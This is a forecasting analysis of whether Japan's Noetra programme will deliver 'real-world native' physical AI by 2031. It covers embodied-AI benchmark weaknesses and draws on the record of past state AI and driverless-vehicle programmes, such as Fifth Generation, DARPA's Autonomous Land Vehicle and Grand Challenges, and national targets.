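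Partial credit helps researchers see whether a robot got closer to finishing a task, but it can hide failures that matter to an owner. In the task results in *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), cooking a frozen pie and tidying a bathroom both have a partial score of 0.700, but the robot finished the pie in seven runs out of ten and the bathroom in only two. Counting only the best results exaggerates a robot's ability even more. When the second-placed team took the best result for each test setup, its success rate was 79.5%, almost double the official figure. A company's demonstration video is weak evidence because it can be selected in the same way. According to *SPEAR-1*, INSAIT's announcement of an open European robot model, robot models can look impressive in short clips and then fail when someone moves the objects or changes the background.

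Simulations also leave out problems such as worn grippers and wet cups. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and Lee, 2025) tests models on real robot arms. Evaluators at seven universities chose their own tasks and scenes, ran two models on each, and compared them. More than 600 comparisons produced a ranking of seven models. Developers can't prepare their models for specific tasks because nobody fixes the tasks in advance. NVIDIA (2026) lists Cosmos 3 as first among open models on RoboArena. But a ranking only shows how models compare with each other, so the top model may still not be good enough for warehouse work.

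### Developers do best on their own tests

The results in *Cosmos 3* also suggest that a test may favor its developer's own model. NVIDIA wrote two of the paper's three driving tests. On one of those two, about how a car behaved at a stop sign, NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 Super scored 81.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 16.3. On ERQA, a set of questions from Google's Gemini Robotics team, Gemini scored 65.2 and Cosmos scored 51.2. On an object test from the makers of RynnBrain, RynnBrain 8B beat them both by at least 20 points.

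There may be nothing improper here, since people who care about stop signs will write questions and collect training data about them. But the effect is large enough to decide a forecast, so a question about 2030 should use tests that Noetra had no part in writing.

| Test | What the model has to do | Human score | Best at release | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | Answer questions about a filmed room | 79 | About 46 (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 63.0 (RynnBrain 8B, June 2026) |
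| PhysBench | Answer questions about objects and events | 95.9 | 49.5 (GPT-4o) | – |
| CaveBench | Infer what happened in an apparatus | – | 68.0 (GPT-6.1 Sol, November 2026) | – |
| IntPhys 2 | Tell possible from impossible events | 96.4 | 57.5 (V-JEPA 2) | 57.9 (V-JEPA 2 with a classifier, November 2026) |
| Physics-IQ | Continue a video of a real experiment | 100 = a second real take | 29.5 | 59.7, or 63.4 with repeated tries (Cosmos 3 Super, June 2026) |
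| BEHAVIOR | Do household tasks in simulation | – | 0.26 with partial credit (a 2025 entry, 50 tasks) | 0.615 with partial credit, 41.2% fully completed (second place, 2026) |
| RoboArena | Control a real robot arm | – | Ranking only | Cosmos 3 first among open models (June 2026) |

### Three versions of the 2030 question

Forecasters can turn the Japanese target into a weak, a middle and a strong question, all with NEDO's deadline of 31 March 2031. Only models and robots that exist on that day count, but the judges have until 30 September 2031 to finish their tests because Noetra may deliver at the last moment. The margins and pass marks are a matter of judgement, but it is most important that forecasters settle them now.

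The weak version takes the programme at its word:

> By 31 March 2031, will Noetra have given Japanese developers the weights of a model that Noetra, NEDO or METI describes in writing as "real-world native"?

To count, a model must be labelled "real-world native AI" and have a working download. Staff at a forecasting platform could check both in an afternoon. Most doubtful cases will concern wording. A model described as "a step towards" real-world native AI would not count. If officials drop the phrase, a new name counts only if they state in writing that it replaces the old one. A release only to Noetra's shareholders does not count. If another company takes over the NEDO contract, its model counts as Noetra's.

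This version of the question is very easy to satisfy. BAAI gave a grander label to a version 0.1, so a press office could probably supply the label required here. The question is still worth asking, because a "no" would mean that the project had been cancelled, renamed or badly delayed.

The middle version adds a measure of quality:

> Will Noetra's best model on that date score within five points of the best other open-weight model on at least two of VSI-Bench-Debiased, PhysBench and Physics-IQ Verified?

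The comparison with other open models follows from the programme's aims. NEDO justifies the 2031 goal partly by international competitiveness, and Japanese firms will be free to download a foreign model if it works better. Five points is a fairly strict margin. On the original Physics-IQ in June 2026, Magi-1 would have met it, with a score of 56.0 against 59.7 for Cosmos 3 Super. NVIDIA's smaller Cosmos 3 Nano, at 50.2, would have missed it.

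The judge should be a Japanese university laboratory with no money from the project, because foreign laboratories may not get the weights. AIST could not do it, as it runs part of the research. The laboratory would test all models itself, with the same settings and number of tries, and follow these rules in doubtful cases:

- The judge runs the two question tests a second time without the pictures. If a model loses fewer than ten points, its result on that test doesn't count.
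- A model that Noetra built from another developer's weights doesn't count. It would probably pass with little effort, and NEDO wants a domestic model precisely so that Japanese firms need not build on foreign ones.
- If the best open model comes within three points of the human score, or of 100 on Physics-IQ Verified, the test is saturated. IntPhys 2's held-out set then takes its place.
- If the laboratory can't obtain Noetra's weights, the answer is no.

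IntPhys 2 is only a reserve because its scores are still close to chance. If the best open model gets 56%, a model that guesses at random comes almost within five points of it. The reserve should therefore be used only if an open model has scored at least 70% on it. Otherwise Noetra has to pass at least two of the remaining tests, and the question has no answer if fewer than two are usable.

The strong version is about work:

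> On that date, will robots running on a Noetra model, or one adapted from it, be able to complete at least 75% of attempts in five workplaces absent from their training data?

The 75% figure is Atom's own target for unfamiliar surroundings in 2029. The robots should also work at at least half the speed of a human worker, as SB Intuitions intends for its packing robots. Without a minimum speed, a robot could pass by taking ten minutes over each cup.

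After the developers had stopped changing the software, an independent testing body would choose the five workplaces and ten ordinary tasks in each. The robots would attempt each task 20 times, and at least 750 of the 1,000 attempts must succeed. They must also succeed at least half the time in every workplace. Otherwise, a robot that succeeded 94% of the time in four tidy warehouses and never in a kitchen would pass with an average of 75.2%.

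An attempt fails if a person takes over, even remotely, or if the robot breaks what it is handling. The Noetra-derived model has to interpret the camera images or choose the movements while the robot works. Training another model on Noetra's synthetic videos is not enough, although METI would count it as use. If no trial has met these conditions by the end of September 2031, the answer is no. This applies even if a good robot exists but nobody has tested it, so forecasters should lower their probability to allow for that. Without this rule, the programme could avoid a bad result by never holding the trial, which would be worse.

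The strong version is harder to meet than it looks because robot makers need time to adapt a model and collect data. A model released in March 2031 is very unlikely to be running in workplaces that month, so a yes would almost certainly depend on an earlier release, probably the multimodal model due in 2029.

### Whether anyone has it and whether Noetra delivers it

A member of parliament who voted to fund the programme wants to know whether it will deliver AI that understands the physical world. A warehouse owner deciding how many people to hire in 2031 may not care who built the robot's model. For her, the useful question is whether anyone will have such AI by then. Each of the three questions therefore needs a second version about the world as a whole.

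The strong version's twin replaces "a Noetra model" with "any model". The weak twin has arguably come true already, since BAAI and NVIDIA both offer what they call world foundation models. The middle question needs different wording, because some open model will always be the best one. Its twin could be whether any model comes within five points of the human score on both PhysBench (a score of at least about 91%) and VSI-Bench-Debiased. The VSI-Bench-Debiased part can't be judged until someone measures the human score on that set.

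Either answer could be yes while the other is no. Japanese warehouses might be full of capable robots that run on foreign models, while Noetra's model is two years late. Or the best open model in 2031 might score 62 on Physics-IQ Verified and Noetra's 58. Noetra would then meet the standard on that test, even though neither model could reliably predict which dominoes will fall.

Success for Noetra guarantees success for the world only in the strong version, because a robot running on Noetra's model is also a robot running on somebody's model. The probability that Noetra passes is then the probability that anyone passes multiplied by the probability that Noetra passes if anyone does. With invented figures of 60% and 25%, the result is 15%. If experts gave such robots a 60% chance, someone who took that as the chance for Japan's programme would overestimate it by a factor of four.

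The middle question has no such ceiling, and rapid progress abroad may even lower the probability of a yes. A much better open model from NVIDIA or a Chinese laboratory in 2030 would help the warehouse owner, but it would also raise the score Noetra has to reach.

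## Collecting the record of state AI programmes of the 1980s and 1990s

METI's predecessor, the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), ran two ten-year programmes that resemble Noetra's. The Fifth Generation Computer Systems project, which began in 1982, aimed at computers that could reason and hold a conversation. Real World Computing followed in 1992 and worked on speech, images and other messy information. The US Defense Department saw the Fifth Generation project as a challenge and ran its own programme, Strategic Computing, from 1983 to 1993. All three ended long ago, so a forecaster can compare what each government promised with what it had at the end, and ask what the work cost and who judged it.

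### A computer to talk to by 1990

MITI asked the Japan Information Processing Development Center (JIPDEC), a non-profit body backed by government and industry, what kind of computer the country would need in the 1990s. JIPDEC's committee of academics and engineers replied in the *Preliminary Report on Study and Research on Fifth-Generation Computers 1979-1980* (1981). The committee wanted a machine that could reason from stored knowledge and that people could instruct by speaking or showing it a picture. It planned to complete prototypes by 1990.

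The committee measured speed in logical inferences per second, or LIPS. One inference is a single step of reasoning, such as concluding that a cup can break because all cups can break. A conventional computer needed 100 to 1,000 instructions for each inference, and the committee estimated that the machines of 1981 ran at 10,000 to 100,000 LIPS. Its target was 100 million to 1 billion LIPS, at least 1,000 times the speed of the fastest of those machines.

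It also set targets for what the computer would do with this speed, each with an interim stage:

| Task | Interim target | Final target |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | 5,000 words | 100,000 words in several languages, 90% accurate, at no more than 30% of the cost of human translation |
| Answering specialist questions | 2,000 words and 1,000 rules | At least 5,000 words and 10,000 rules |
| Typing from speech | Simple sentences, hundreds to thousands of words | About 10,000 words, with automatic correction of errors |
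| Recognising speakers | 50 to 60 people | Several hundred people |
| Storing and finding pictures | About 10,000 | About 100,000, each found in a tenth of a second on average |
| Playing Go | Tenth kyu, a casual player's level | First dan, a strong amateur's level |

These targets are much easier to check than anything NEDO has published for Noetra's 2031 model, but they are still ambiguous in places. For example, 90% accuracy in translation could mean getting nine words in ten right or nine sentences in ten right, and the second is far harder.

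Beyond the targets, the committee described what it expected the new computers to do for Japan. It believed that robots with senses and intelligence close to a human's would arrive in the 1990s and work in farming, fishing, transport and nursing. It also passed on a suggestion that farming and fishing might become efficient enough to make the country self-sufficient in food. Nobody had a budget for these predictions about society, but they were a large part of what made the project famous.

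### The machine ICOT delivered

In 1982 MITI and the computer companies set up the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) to do the work. *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993) gives an account of the schedule and finances by Koichi Furukawa, who had worked on the project. The plan allowed three years for basic technologies, then four for subsystems and three for a complete prototype with a thousand processors.

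The three phases of the Fifth Generation Computer Project cost about 8 billion, 22 billion and 21 billion yen, and an extra year cost 3.6 billion. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) gives the total as 54.15 billion yen, or about $417 million, and the workforce as around 100 young engineers. MITI paid the full cost. According to Creative Computing (1984), the participating companies had contributed no money by the project's third year, although about 100 of their people helped part-time. For a single year, METI has pledged Noetra seven times the project's total, before adjusting for inflation.

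ICOT had based its research on Prolog, a language in which a program consists of logical statements. This became a serious technical problem because Prolog had no built-in way to run many steps at once, which a computer with a thousand processors needs to do. Kazunori Ueda, an ICOT researcher, designed a new language that could run steps in parallel, and ICOT built its main programming language, KL1, on his design. Furukawa considered this the most important achievement of the project.

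The parallel machines worked. In 1992 ICOT invited foreign researchers to evaluate them, and Tärnlund's *FGCS Project Evaluation Report* put their speed at about 100 million LIPS. Feigenbaum and Shrobe's *The Japanese National Fifth Generation Project* (1993) gave 150 million. Both figures are at the low end of the target range. Furukawa's figures imply about 200,000 LIPS per processor, so 500 processors would be enough to reach Tärnlund's 100 million.

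Two details make the success a little less clear. Tärnlund noted that "these LIPS may not quite be the original LIPS", presumably because a step in KL1 is not the same amount of reasoning as a step in Prolog. ICOT's *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* counts about 1,000 processors "in total", spread over several machines, whereas the plan was for one prototype with a thousand. In 1993, Furukawa was still forecasting the upper target of 1 billion LIPS, for a large machine in about 2000.

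Whether ICOT was on time depends on which plan we use. JIPDEC's committee had named 1990, and measured against that date the prototype was about two years late. But MITI started the project in 1982 with a ten-year schedule, and ICOT had its prototype in 1992, as that schedule ended. The eleventh year was for evaluation and improvements. For a base rate, it seems fairest to use the schedule in force when the government began to pay, since a committee's proposal binds nobody. The drawback is that in 1981 readers and newspapers had only the 1990 date to go by.

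### What happened to speech, translation and Go

The goals for intelligence fared much worse, largely because ICOT stopped working towards them. By the mid-1980s it was concentrating on machines and languages for logical reasoning, and did little or no direct research on how computers might see or listen. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that computer specialists thought the project had "veered off" from artificial intelligence into parallel processing and logic programming. In the same article, Ewing Lusk of Argonne National Laboratory in the United States thought the Japanese were "pretty much on track". Both judgements were reasonable, because Lusk was talking about the computer, which was on track, and the specialists were talking about what people had expected it to do.

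By the end, the official goals had narrowed to roughly what the project had achieved. Furukawa's summary of the committee's proposals includes the thousand processors and the LIPS target but omits the targets for translation, speech, pictures and Go. An evaluator who started from his summary would find that the project had done nearly everything it set out to do. Tärnlund said openly that he would judge ICOT by its plan for parallel computing and leave aside the wider vision, and he ranked its work with the best in the world.

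ICOT built applications for legal reasoning, genetic data and automatic programming, and described some of them as good enough for practical use. According to Feigenbaum and Shrobe, they were only demonstrations and nobody had put them to work. ICOT's researchers also wrote software that played Go, but no program anywhere was close to first dan in 1992. Programs reached that level around 2008 by playing out thousands of random games, a method that did not draw on ICOT's work in logic.

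Similarly, MITI's project delivered neither translation nor dictation. Both eventually became cheap and common through methods that learn from large amounts of data, developed mostly outside Japan.

The computer makers that had lent ICOT their engineers were also disappointed. Feigenbaum and Shrobe blamed the shortage of applications that customers found useful, and ICOT's reliance on a language that few programmers used. Much of the software ran only on ICOT's own hardware, so MITI paid for two more years of work, partly to move it to ordinary Unix computers. In NEDO's terms, ICOT had produced its output without achieving the intended outcome.

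### The case for ICOT, and who made it

*ICOT Evaluation Report* (Tick, 1992) observed that most foreign researchers praised the vision and saw the uncompetitive hardware as the main failure. Tick thought they had overlooked the people. Engineers from rival companies had worked side by side at ICOT, exchanged email with colleagues abroad and published their results, all of which was unusual in Japanese corporate research at the time. An exceptionally high share of them earned doctorates, and several became professors. *Evaluation of the FGCS Project* expected Japanese industry to benefit as staff returned to their companies, but also argued that fixed phases and milestones had handicapped the research.

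In *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, Treleaven valued the plan itself most. MITI had brought the leading experts together, gathered the best information from around the world, built a consensus and passed the result on to Japanese companies. If he was right, a roadmap can be useful even when its dates are wrong, because many people can use it to decide what to work on.

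Some of these results had been promised. Shapiro (1992) reread his own report on the project from ten years earlier and found that its aims had included original research and greater prestige for Japan. JIPDEC had also wanted to experiment with new ways of organising research. An evaluator can fairly give ICOT credit for all of these. But training a generation of good computer scientists should not count as delivering a machine that takes dictation, because a forecaster who accepts that kind of substitution will never record a miss.

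Most of the evaluators also had some connection to the project. Tick had spent a year at ICOT on a visitors' grant. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, began by describing his dealings with its researchers so that readers could allow for them. *The Fifth Generation Project* (Shapiro, Warren and colleagues, 1993), published in *Communications of the ACM*, a leading computing journal, had nine authors. At least four of them had worked at ICOT, including its research director, Kazuhiro Fuchi. Feigenbaum had co-written a well-known book in 1983 that warned Americans about the Japanese challenge, but he also knew the field at first hand. His *Knowledge-based systems in Japan* (Feigenbaum, 1993) describes a panel's visits to 19 Japanese sites. These connections are a reason to give less weight to words like "superb" and to code each milestone from what the machines did, but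 not to doubt the measured speeds, which roughly agree.

### Real World Computing

The next programme, Real World Computing, ran from 1992 to 2001 and is the closest to Noetra's in its wording. It aimed at "flexible" information processing, meaning computers that could cope with incomplete and ambiguous information, such as speech in a noisy room or a half-hidden object. Logic had proved a poor tool for this, so the researchers turned to statistical learning and neural networks. They also worked on large parallel computers and on computing with light.

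In 1997, halfway through the programme, its managers narrowed the work to real-world intelligence and to parallel and distributed computing. The computing work had a clear success with SCore, software that joined ordinary PCs into a cluster powerful enough to rank among the world's fastest computers. Using ordinary PCs was a sensible change after ICOT's experience with special hardware. In real-world intelligence, researchers built Jijo-2, an office robot that could navigate corridors and talk to the people it met. They also released a collection of recorded music that scientists still use to test music analysis software.

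These are useful results, but it is hard to say whether they amount to success. A robot that guides visitors down a corridor handles real-world information flexibly in some sense, but the programme set no test for "flexible", just as Noetra's plan sets none for "understand". It is safer to leave this programme out of a count of milestones than to invent a standard for it thirty years later. Leaving it out does bias the count, which will then include only programmes with goals precise enough to show a failure.

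### A vehicle that had to drive itself

The best American comparison for physical AI is the Autonomous Land Vehicle, one of three military applications in the Strategic Computing plan that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) published in October 1983. The others were an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. All three applications needed far more computing power than anyone had, and DARPA wanted that need to force progress in chips, parallel computers and AI. The programme cost about $1 billion over ten years.

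For the vehicle, DARPA set a goal for nearly every year:

- 1985: follow 20 km of road at up to 10 km/h.
- 1986: cover the same distance at up to 20 km/h and steer around simple obstacles.
- 1987: plan a route across 10 km of open desert and drive it at up to 5 km/h.
- 1988: find a way through a network of roads at up to 30 km/h.
- After that: cross rougher and wooded country, and finally a mixture of roads and open ground.

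This list is well suited to forecasting. Each step has a date, a distance, a speed and a type of terrain, so an observer could have judged most of it with simple measurements.

Martin Marietta, a defence company, built the vehicle, an eight-wheeled truck full of computers, and tested it near Denver. In May 1985 the truck followed about a kilometre of road at 3 km/h. By November it had reached 10 km/h, the speed set for that year, but on a road much shorter than 20 km. It later managed about 20 km/h on a clear road, but it had to drive much more slowly around obstacles, and shadows could confuse its vision system.

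The desert goal proved harder. In 1987 a team from Hughes Research Laboratories got the vehicle across about 600 metres of rough ground at roughly 3 km/h, which was 6% of the planned distance and a little over half the planned top speed. But the ground had steep slopes, gullies and large rocks, so it was probably worse than the open desert DARPA had in mind. The run was also the first time a vehicle had used a map and its own sensors to drive itself across such terrain.

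DARPA ended the series of demonstrations in 1988 without finding out whether the vehicle could meet the later goals, and the Strategic Computing programme shifted from AI towards high-performance computing. A new head of DARPA's computing office had already cut the AI budget in 1987 because he did not believe that AI was about to take off. The remaining money for driverless vehicles went into research and into less ambitious machines that a soldier could partly control from a distance.

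Defenders of the programme can point to several results. DARPA helped pay for the Connection Machine, an early computer with thousands of processors that Tärnlund treated as the American rival to ICOT's. DARPA also paid to train many of the people who later worked on driverless cars. At Carnegie Mellon University it funded Navlab, a series of test vehicles. The first burned in 1989 when its cooling system leaked onto the computers, but in 1995 Navlab 5 steered itself almost all the way from Pittsburgh to San Diego while a person worked the pedals.

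Driving across desert took longer to achieve. In 2005 five driverless vehicles finished a DARPA race over more than 200 km of desert tracks, 18 years after the date set in the 1983 plan. The organisers gave every team a detailed list of positions to drive through, which made the task easier. From 2004 to 2008 DARPA ran another research programme because robots were still slow and unreliable at finding their own way across rough ground.

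So the planners of 1983 chose the right direction but misjudged the pace, more so off the road than on it. The desert result may be more relevant to Noetra's prospects than the road result, because a road has edges and a fairly even surface, while a kitchen or a small factory is full of objects that nobody has arranged for a robot.

### Coding the milestones

In the table below, "met" means that the programme reached the stated level by the date in the schedule it was funded under, and "met late" means that it did so afterwards. "Met in part" means that the results were of the right kind but fell short of the stated level. "Dropped" means that the programme stopped trying, regardless of what others achieved later. For the goals JIPDEC set for the final stage, the table uses the end of ICOT's ten-year schedule as the date. Several codes are debatable. A strict judge would call 600 metres of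 a planned 10 km a failure, and using JIPDEC's original date would change the LIPS target to "met late".

| Programme | Milestone | Due | Result | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation | At least 100 million LIPS | March 1992 | 100 to 150 million | Met |
| Fifth Generation | Prototype with 1,000 processors | March 1992 | About 1,000, over several machines | Met in part |
| Fifth Generation | Answers to specialist questions, with 10,000 rules | March 1992 | Demonstrations, such as legal reasoning | Met in part |
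| Fifth Generation | Go at first dan | March 1992 | A weaker program | Met in part |
| Fifth Generation | Translation with 100,000 words at 90% accuracy | March 1992 | No such system | Dropped |
| Fifth Generation | Typing from speech with 10,000 words | March 1992 | No such system | Dropped |
| Fifth Generation | Finding pictures among 100,000 | March 1992 | No such system | Dropped |
| Real World Computing | Flexible processing of real-world information | 2001 | An office robot, cluster software and research data | Not coded, as it had no pass mark |
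| Strategic Computing | 20 km of road at up to 10 km/h | 1985 | Speed reached on a shorter road | Met in part |
| Strategic Computing | Obstacles on a road at up to 20 km/h | 1986 | Speed reached later, and only on a clear road | Met in part |
| Strategic Computing | 10 km of desert at up to 5 km/h | 1987 | About 600 m of rough ground at 3 km/h | Met in part |
| Strategic Computing | Road networks, woods and mixed terrain | From 1988 | DARPA ended the demonstrations | Dropped |

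## Collecting the record of government targets for driverless vehicles and robots

In October 2000, twelve years after DARPA ended its desert demonstrations, Congress gave the US military a new target date for driverless vehicles. The *Floyd D. Spence National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2001* (U.S. Congress, 2000) set the goal that "by 2015, one-third of the operational ground combat vehicles are unmanned". Britain, Japan, South Korea and China later set their own target dates for driverless vehicles and robots, and many of those dates have passed.

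### One third of the Army's future fleet

The American goal was easier to meet than it sounds. Congress counted semi-autonomous and remotely controlled vehicles as unmanned, as well as autonomous ones. The goal also covered only vehicles from Future Combat Systems (FCS), a planned family of networked Army vehicles. The Army could have kept thousands of ordinary tanks and still met the goal if one in three FCS vehicles were unmanned. Journalists often missed this restriction. In 2020, for example, FedScoop described the goal as 30% of *all* Army vehicles.

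The definition also tied the goal to a single programme. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, warned in *Defense Acquisitions* that FCS lacked firm requirements and mature technologies. The Pentagon cancelled FCS in June 2009, after six years and about $18 billion, according to a later *Defense Acquisitions* (Sullivan, 2011), so the 2015 goal, read literally, then applied to a fleet that no longer existed.

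The Army spent two more years developing the equipment that would have let FCS vehicles drive themselves. GAO's *Cancellation of the Army's Autonomous Navigation System* (2012) puts the hardware at about 90% complete and the software at about 75% when the Army canceled the system in 2011. The missing software included some of the hardest parts, such as driving at higher speeds and safely following a soldier on foot. The contractor also still had to meet FCS requirements after FCS ended, so the system carried extra sensors to let a vehicle drive backwards as fast as forwards. A panel of robotics experts, which had ten days and ran no field tests, compared it with six other systems, including Google's driverless car, and found nothing unique in its basic navigation. But it could drive off road, while the commercial systems had stayed almost entirely on pavement.

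As the deadline approached, the Army's acquisition chief, Heidi Shyu, said that the Army would fall well short of its target. She called the one-third target "pretty aggressive" and said it had proved too expensive and technically difficult, according to Defense Daily's *Army UGVs Must Meet 'Specific' Roles, Official Says*. The Army did find robots useful for neutralising roadside bombs.

### Three races

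The same law set aside $100 million for DARPA and the armed services to demonstrate unmanned aircraft and ground vehicles. DARPA (2006) presented its best-known project, the Grand Challenge, as a way to support the 2015 goal. DARPA offered $1 million to the team whose vehicle drove itself across 229 km of the Mojave Desert in the shortest time, provided it took less than ten hours. Fifteen vehicles set off on 13 March 2004, but none finished, and the best covered 12 km.

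DARPA's director, Tony Tether, said it "didn't matter to us if anybody completed the course", because the aim was to spark interest (Route Fifty, *Online Extra*, 2004). He had a point, since more than 100 teams had applied.

The agency announced a second race the next day and later doubled the prize, according to DARPA (2014). To choose 23 finalists from 195 applicants, DARPA's staff watched the teams' videos, visited 118 teams and ran trials on a speedway. In October 2005 five vehicles completed a 212-km course. Stanford University's Stanley, a modified Volkswagen, won in 6 hours and 53 minutes, and three others also beat the ten-hour limit. The fifth, a huge truck, had to stop overnight and finished the next day. All but one of the 23 vehicles drove farther than the best vehicle had in the 2004 race, 19 months earlier.

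In November 2007 DARPA moved the race to a closed air base laid out as a town, where vehicles had to merge, park and cross junctions in moving traffic. Of the 89 teams that applied, DARPA invited 35 to the qualifying round. Eleven reached the final and six finished. According to DARPA, Carnegie Mellon University's car won in just over four hours.

### Why the races succeeded and the fleet failed

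A race with many entrants can meet its goal even if only one of them succeeds. If each of the 23 finalists in 2005 had only a 10% chance of finishing, independently of the others, the chance of at least one finisher would have been 1 − 0.9²³, or about 91%. The teams used similar sensors and learned from each other, so their chances weren't independent, but DARPA was still in a much safer position than the Army, which depended on one programme. FRONTia, with a single winning bid, is closer to the Army's position.

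The races were also much less demanding than war. DARPA closed the area around the 2005 route, and a staffed vehicle with a remote stop switch followed each competitor. Stanley had to work for one day, with its makers nearby, while an Army vehicle has to survive shocks and electronic interference, and ordinary soldiers have to be able to repair it. Even in its report celebrating the 2005 race, DARPA wrote that a vehicle able to operate safely in all environments "remains a challenge".

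Meeting a target also requires a buyer who wants the fleet enough to pay for it. GAO found that after FCS ended, the Defense Department had no validated requirement for an autonomous ground vehicle, meaning no senior body had formally confirmed the need. Commanders in Iraq and Afghanistan had asked for robots to deal with roadside bombs, but officials ranked other needs higher. The 2005 race cost DARPA $9.8 million, including the prize, whereas the Army expected to free about $2.5 billion over five years by cancelling its navigation system and the vehicle meant to carry it.

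The desert races did not affect the Army's fleet, but R&D World traces the robotaxis now driving in San Francisco and Shanghai back to those races and, before them, to the 2000 goal.

### American ground robots in 2026

The Army has restarted its work on robotic vehicles several times. In 2019 it planned robotic combat vehicles in three sizes, which soldiers in other vehicles would control. By 2024 it had cut the three sizes to one and planned to deliver it to the first unit in fiscal 2028. After a test of off-road software in June 2024, an official said that industry was "nowhere near where people think". The Army halted the work in May 2025, when each vehicle would have cost almost $3 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) Program* (2025).

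The Army then asked companies about a more commercial design (Defense Daily, *Army Pursuing New Unmanned Ground Commercial Robotic Vehicle Effort*). It also gave three firms a total of about $15.5 million to fit self-driving software to existing vehicles for soldiers to try in May 2026 (John, 2025, *Army awards three OTA agreements for UxS Autonomy*). By July 2026, eleven years after the deadline, Army leaders were still working out what ground robots were for, and had narrowed their priorities to clearing obstacles, carrying supplies and firing weapons (Breaking Defense, 2026). An October memo ordered a new command for autonomous systems (Scanlon, 2026, *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare*).

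Ukraine has moved much faster with simpler machines. It contracted 25,000 ground robots for the first half of 2026, and its defence minister counted more than 9,000 missions in March, according to SOFX's *Army's New Robotics Hub Seeks Dual-Role UGV for Resupply and Casualty Evacuation*. Croxton (2026) points out in *Pentagon is beginning to follow Ukraine into wider use of ground robots* that many American models are more complicated than the expendable ones Ukraine buys. Most Ukrainian robots haul supplies or evacuate the wounded, so they wouldn't have counted as combat vehicles. But Ukraine's progress suggests that the Americans lacked an urgent need and a cheap design as well as good software.

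### Britain's driverless cars by 2021

In November 2017 the British chancellor, Philip Hammond, told a television interviewer that he aimed to have "fully driverless cars" in use by 2021, with no safety attendant on board, according to Road Safety GB's *Government confirms driverless cars to be tested on UK roads in 2018* (2017). In his budget a few days later, the government said it wanted "fully self-driving cars, without a human operator, on UK roads by 2021", as quoted in Out-Law News' *Budget 2017*.

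The word "wanted" makes this a target. Two years before the deadline, the transport department made the target firmer by saying it was "on track to meet its commitment", according to TechHQ's *Driverless cars 'on track' to hit UK roads by 2021*.

Britain had no driverless cars in public use at the end of 2021. Out-Law News, which a law firm publishes, had interpreted the budget more modestly, as a plan to allow *testing* without a safety operator by 2021. Even by that measure Britain was slightly late, because the first vehicle with nobody aboard drove on public roads in Oxford in May 2022.

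The law was further behind than the cars. In 2018 the government asked its official advisers on law reform to work out who should be responsible when a car drives itself, and they delivered their final report in January 2022, after the deadline. Ministers then published a new plan, the UK government's *Connected & Automated Mobility 2025* (2022), with the next target date in its title. Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act in May 2024. A year later ministers set spring 2026 for the first commercial pilots of driverless taxis and buses, and the second half of 2027 for the full Act to take effect. On that timetable, companies could run only pilot services in 2026, and private buyers couldn't yet get a car that the Act treats as self-driving.

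The technology alone is unlikely to explain this delay, since driverless taxis were already carrying passengers in American and Chinese cities by 2022. A government that promises driverless cars by a certain date is also promising, usually implicitly, to have the rules ready by then.

### Japan's robot market and its fifty driverless services

The Japanese government's *New Robot Strategy* (Headquarters for Japan's Economic Revitalization, 2015) set goals for 2020 in five fields, including manufacturing, nursing and farming. Nation Thailand's *Japan plans robot revolution* reports the best-known goal, Prime Minister Shinzo Abe's aim to double the market for industrial robots to 1.2 trillion yen and increase the market for service robots twentyfold to the same size.

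Commentators doubted the plan from the start. Daiwa Institute of Research (2015) noted that the service-robot market would need "discontinuous" growth to reach twice the size of the existing industrial-robot market in the five years remaining. The Heritage Foundation's *Robotics Answers* suggested that the plan might be more than the government or the public could handle by 2020.

Industrial robots fell short of their target. Japanese makers' annual orders, including exports, first passed 1 trillion yen in 2021. The target for service robots is harder to judge because the market's size depends on what counts as a robot, and the strategy's definition was so broad that it could include cars and household appliances.

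Japanese companies already had half of the world market for factory robots when the strategy began, according to Financial Tribune. The EU-Japan Centre credits the strategy with making Japan a world leader that manufactured 47% of the world's robots by 2020. The two shares may not be strictly comparable, but they show no gain.

Japan's targets for driverless transport depended more on technology. City-Yuwa's *Autonomous Vehicles An Overview of the Current Situation in Japan* (2025) explains that Japanese law uses the levels of automation defined by SAE, an engineering society. At Level 3 the car drives itself in some conditions, but a person must take over when the car signals. At Level 4 the car drives itself within set conditions, such as a particular route, and nobody needs to take over.

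In 2021 the Japanese government aimed to expand self-driving vehicles to more than 40 locations by 2025, according to The Star's *Japan steps up self-driving to revive rural areas, help elderly* (2021). METI's *Launch of Level 4 System Mobility Acceleration Committee* (2023) gave the target as driverless services in about 50 locations by fiscal 2025. The first Level 4 service had opened in May 2023 in the town of Eiheiji, where slow electric carts follow a cable under a path. With about a year left, only around ten places had services licensed to run without a driver, about forty short of the target.

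In fiscal 2024 Japan's transport ministry subsidised self-driving trials in about 100 places. An official who counted those could report double the target, but most had a safety driver aboard, so passengers would notice little change. Japan meanwhile adopted a larger target of 100 locations for fiscal 2027, according to Báo Nghệ An's *Japan aims for 10,000 level 4 self-driving cars by 2030*.

### South Korea had the rules before the cars

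In 2015 South Korea planned to have Level 3 cars on sale by 2020. It issued safety standards for them in January 2020, earlier than almost any other country, but its carmakers had no such car to sell. In 2022 the transport ministry moved the target to the end of that year, and the carmakers then put off their launches again.

The ministry's 2022 roadmap also promised Level 4 buses and shuttles by 2025. Self-driving buses were running in Seoul by then, generally with a safety operator on board. Britain had the opposite problem, as companies were ready to test before Parliament had written the rules. In both countries the date depended on whichever was slower, the technology or the rules, so a government could have one ready on time and still miss its target.

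### China's numbers and China's adjectives

China's 2017 plan for AI combined measurable and unmeasurable goals. The country's AI was to be on par with the most advanced in the world by 2020, and some of its technology was to lead the world by 2025. The plan also set targets for the core AI industry to exceed 150 billion yuan in 2020 and 400 billion in 2025.

China met the financial goals. Estimates for 2020 ranged from about 150 billion to 300 billion yuan, depending on which companies the analysts included, and by 2023 the figure was close to 580 billion. The wide range makes the 2020 result less impressive, though every estimate met or exceeded the target.

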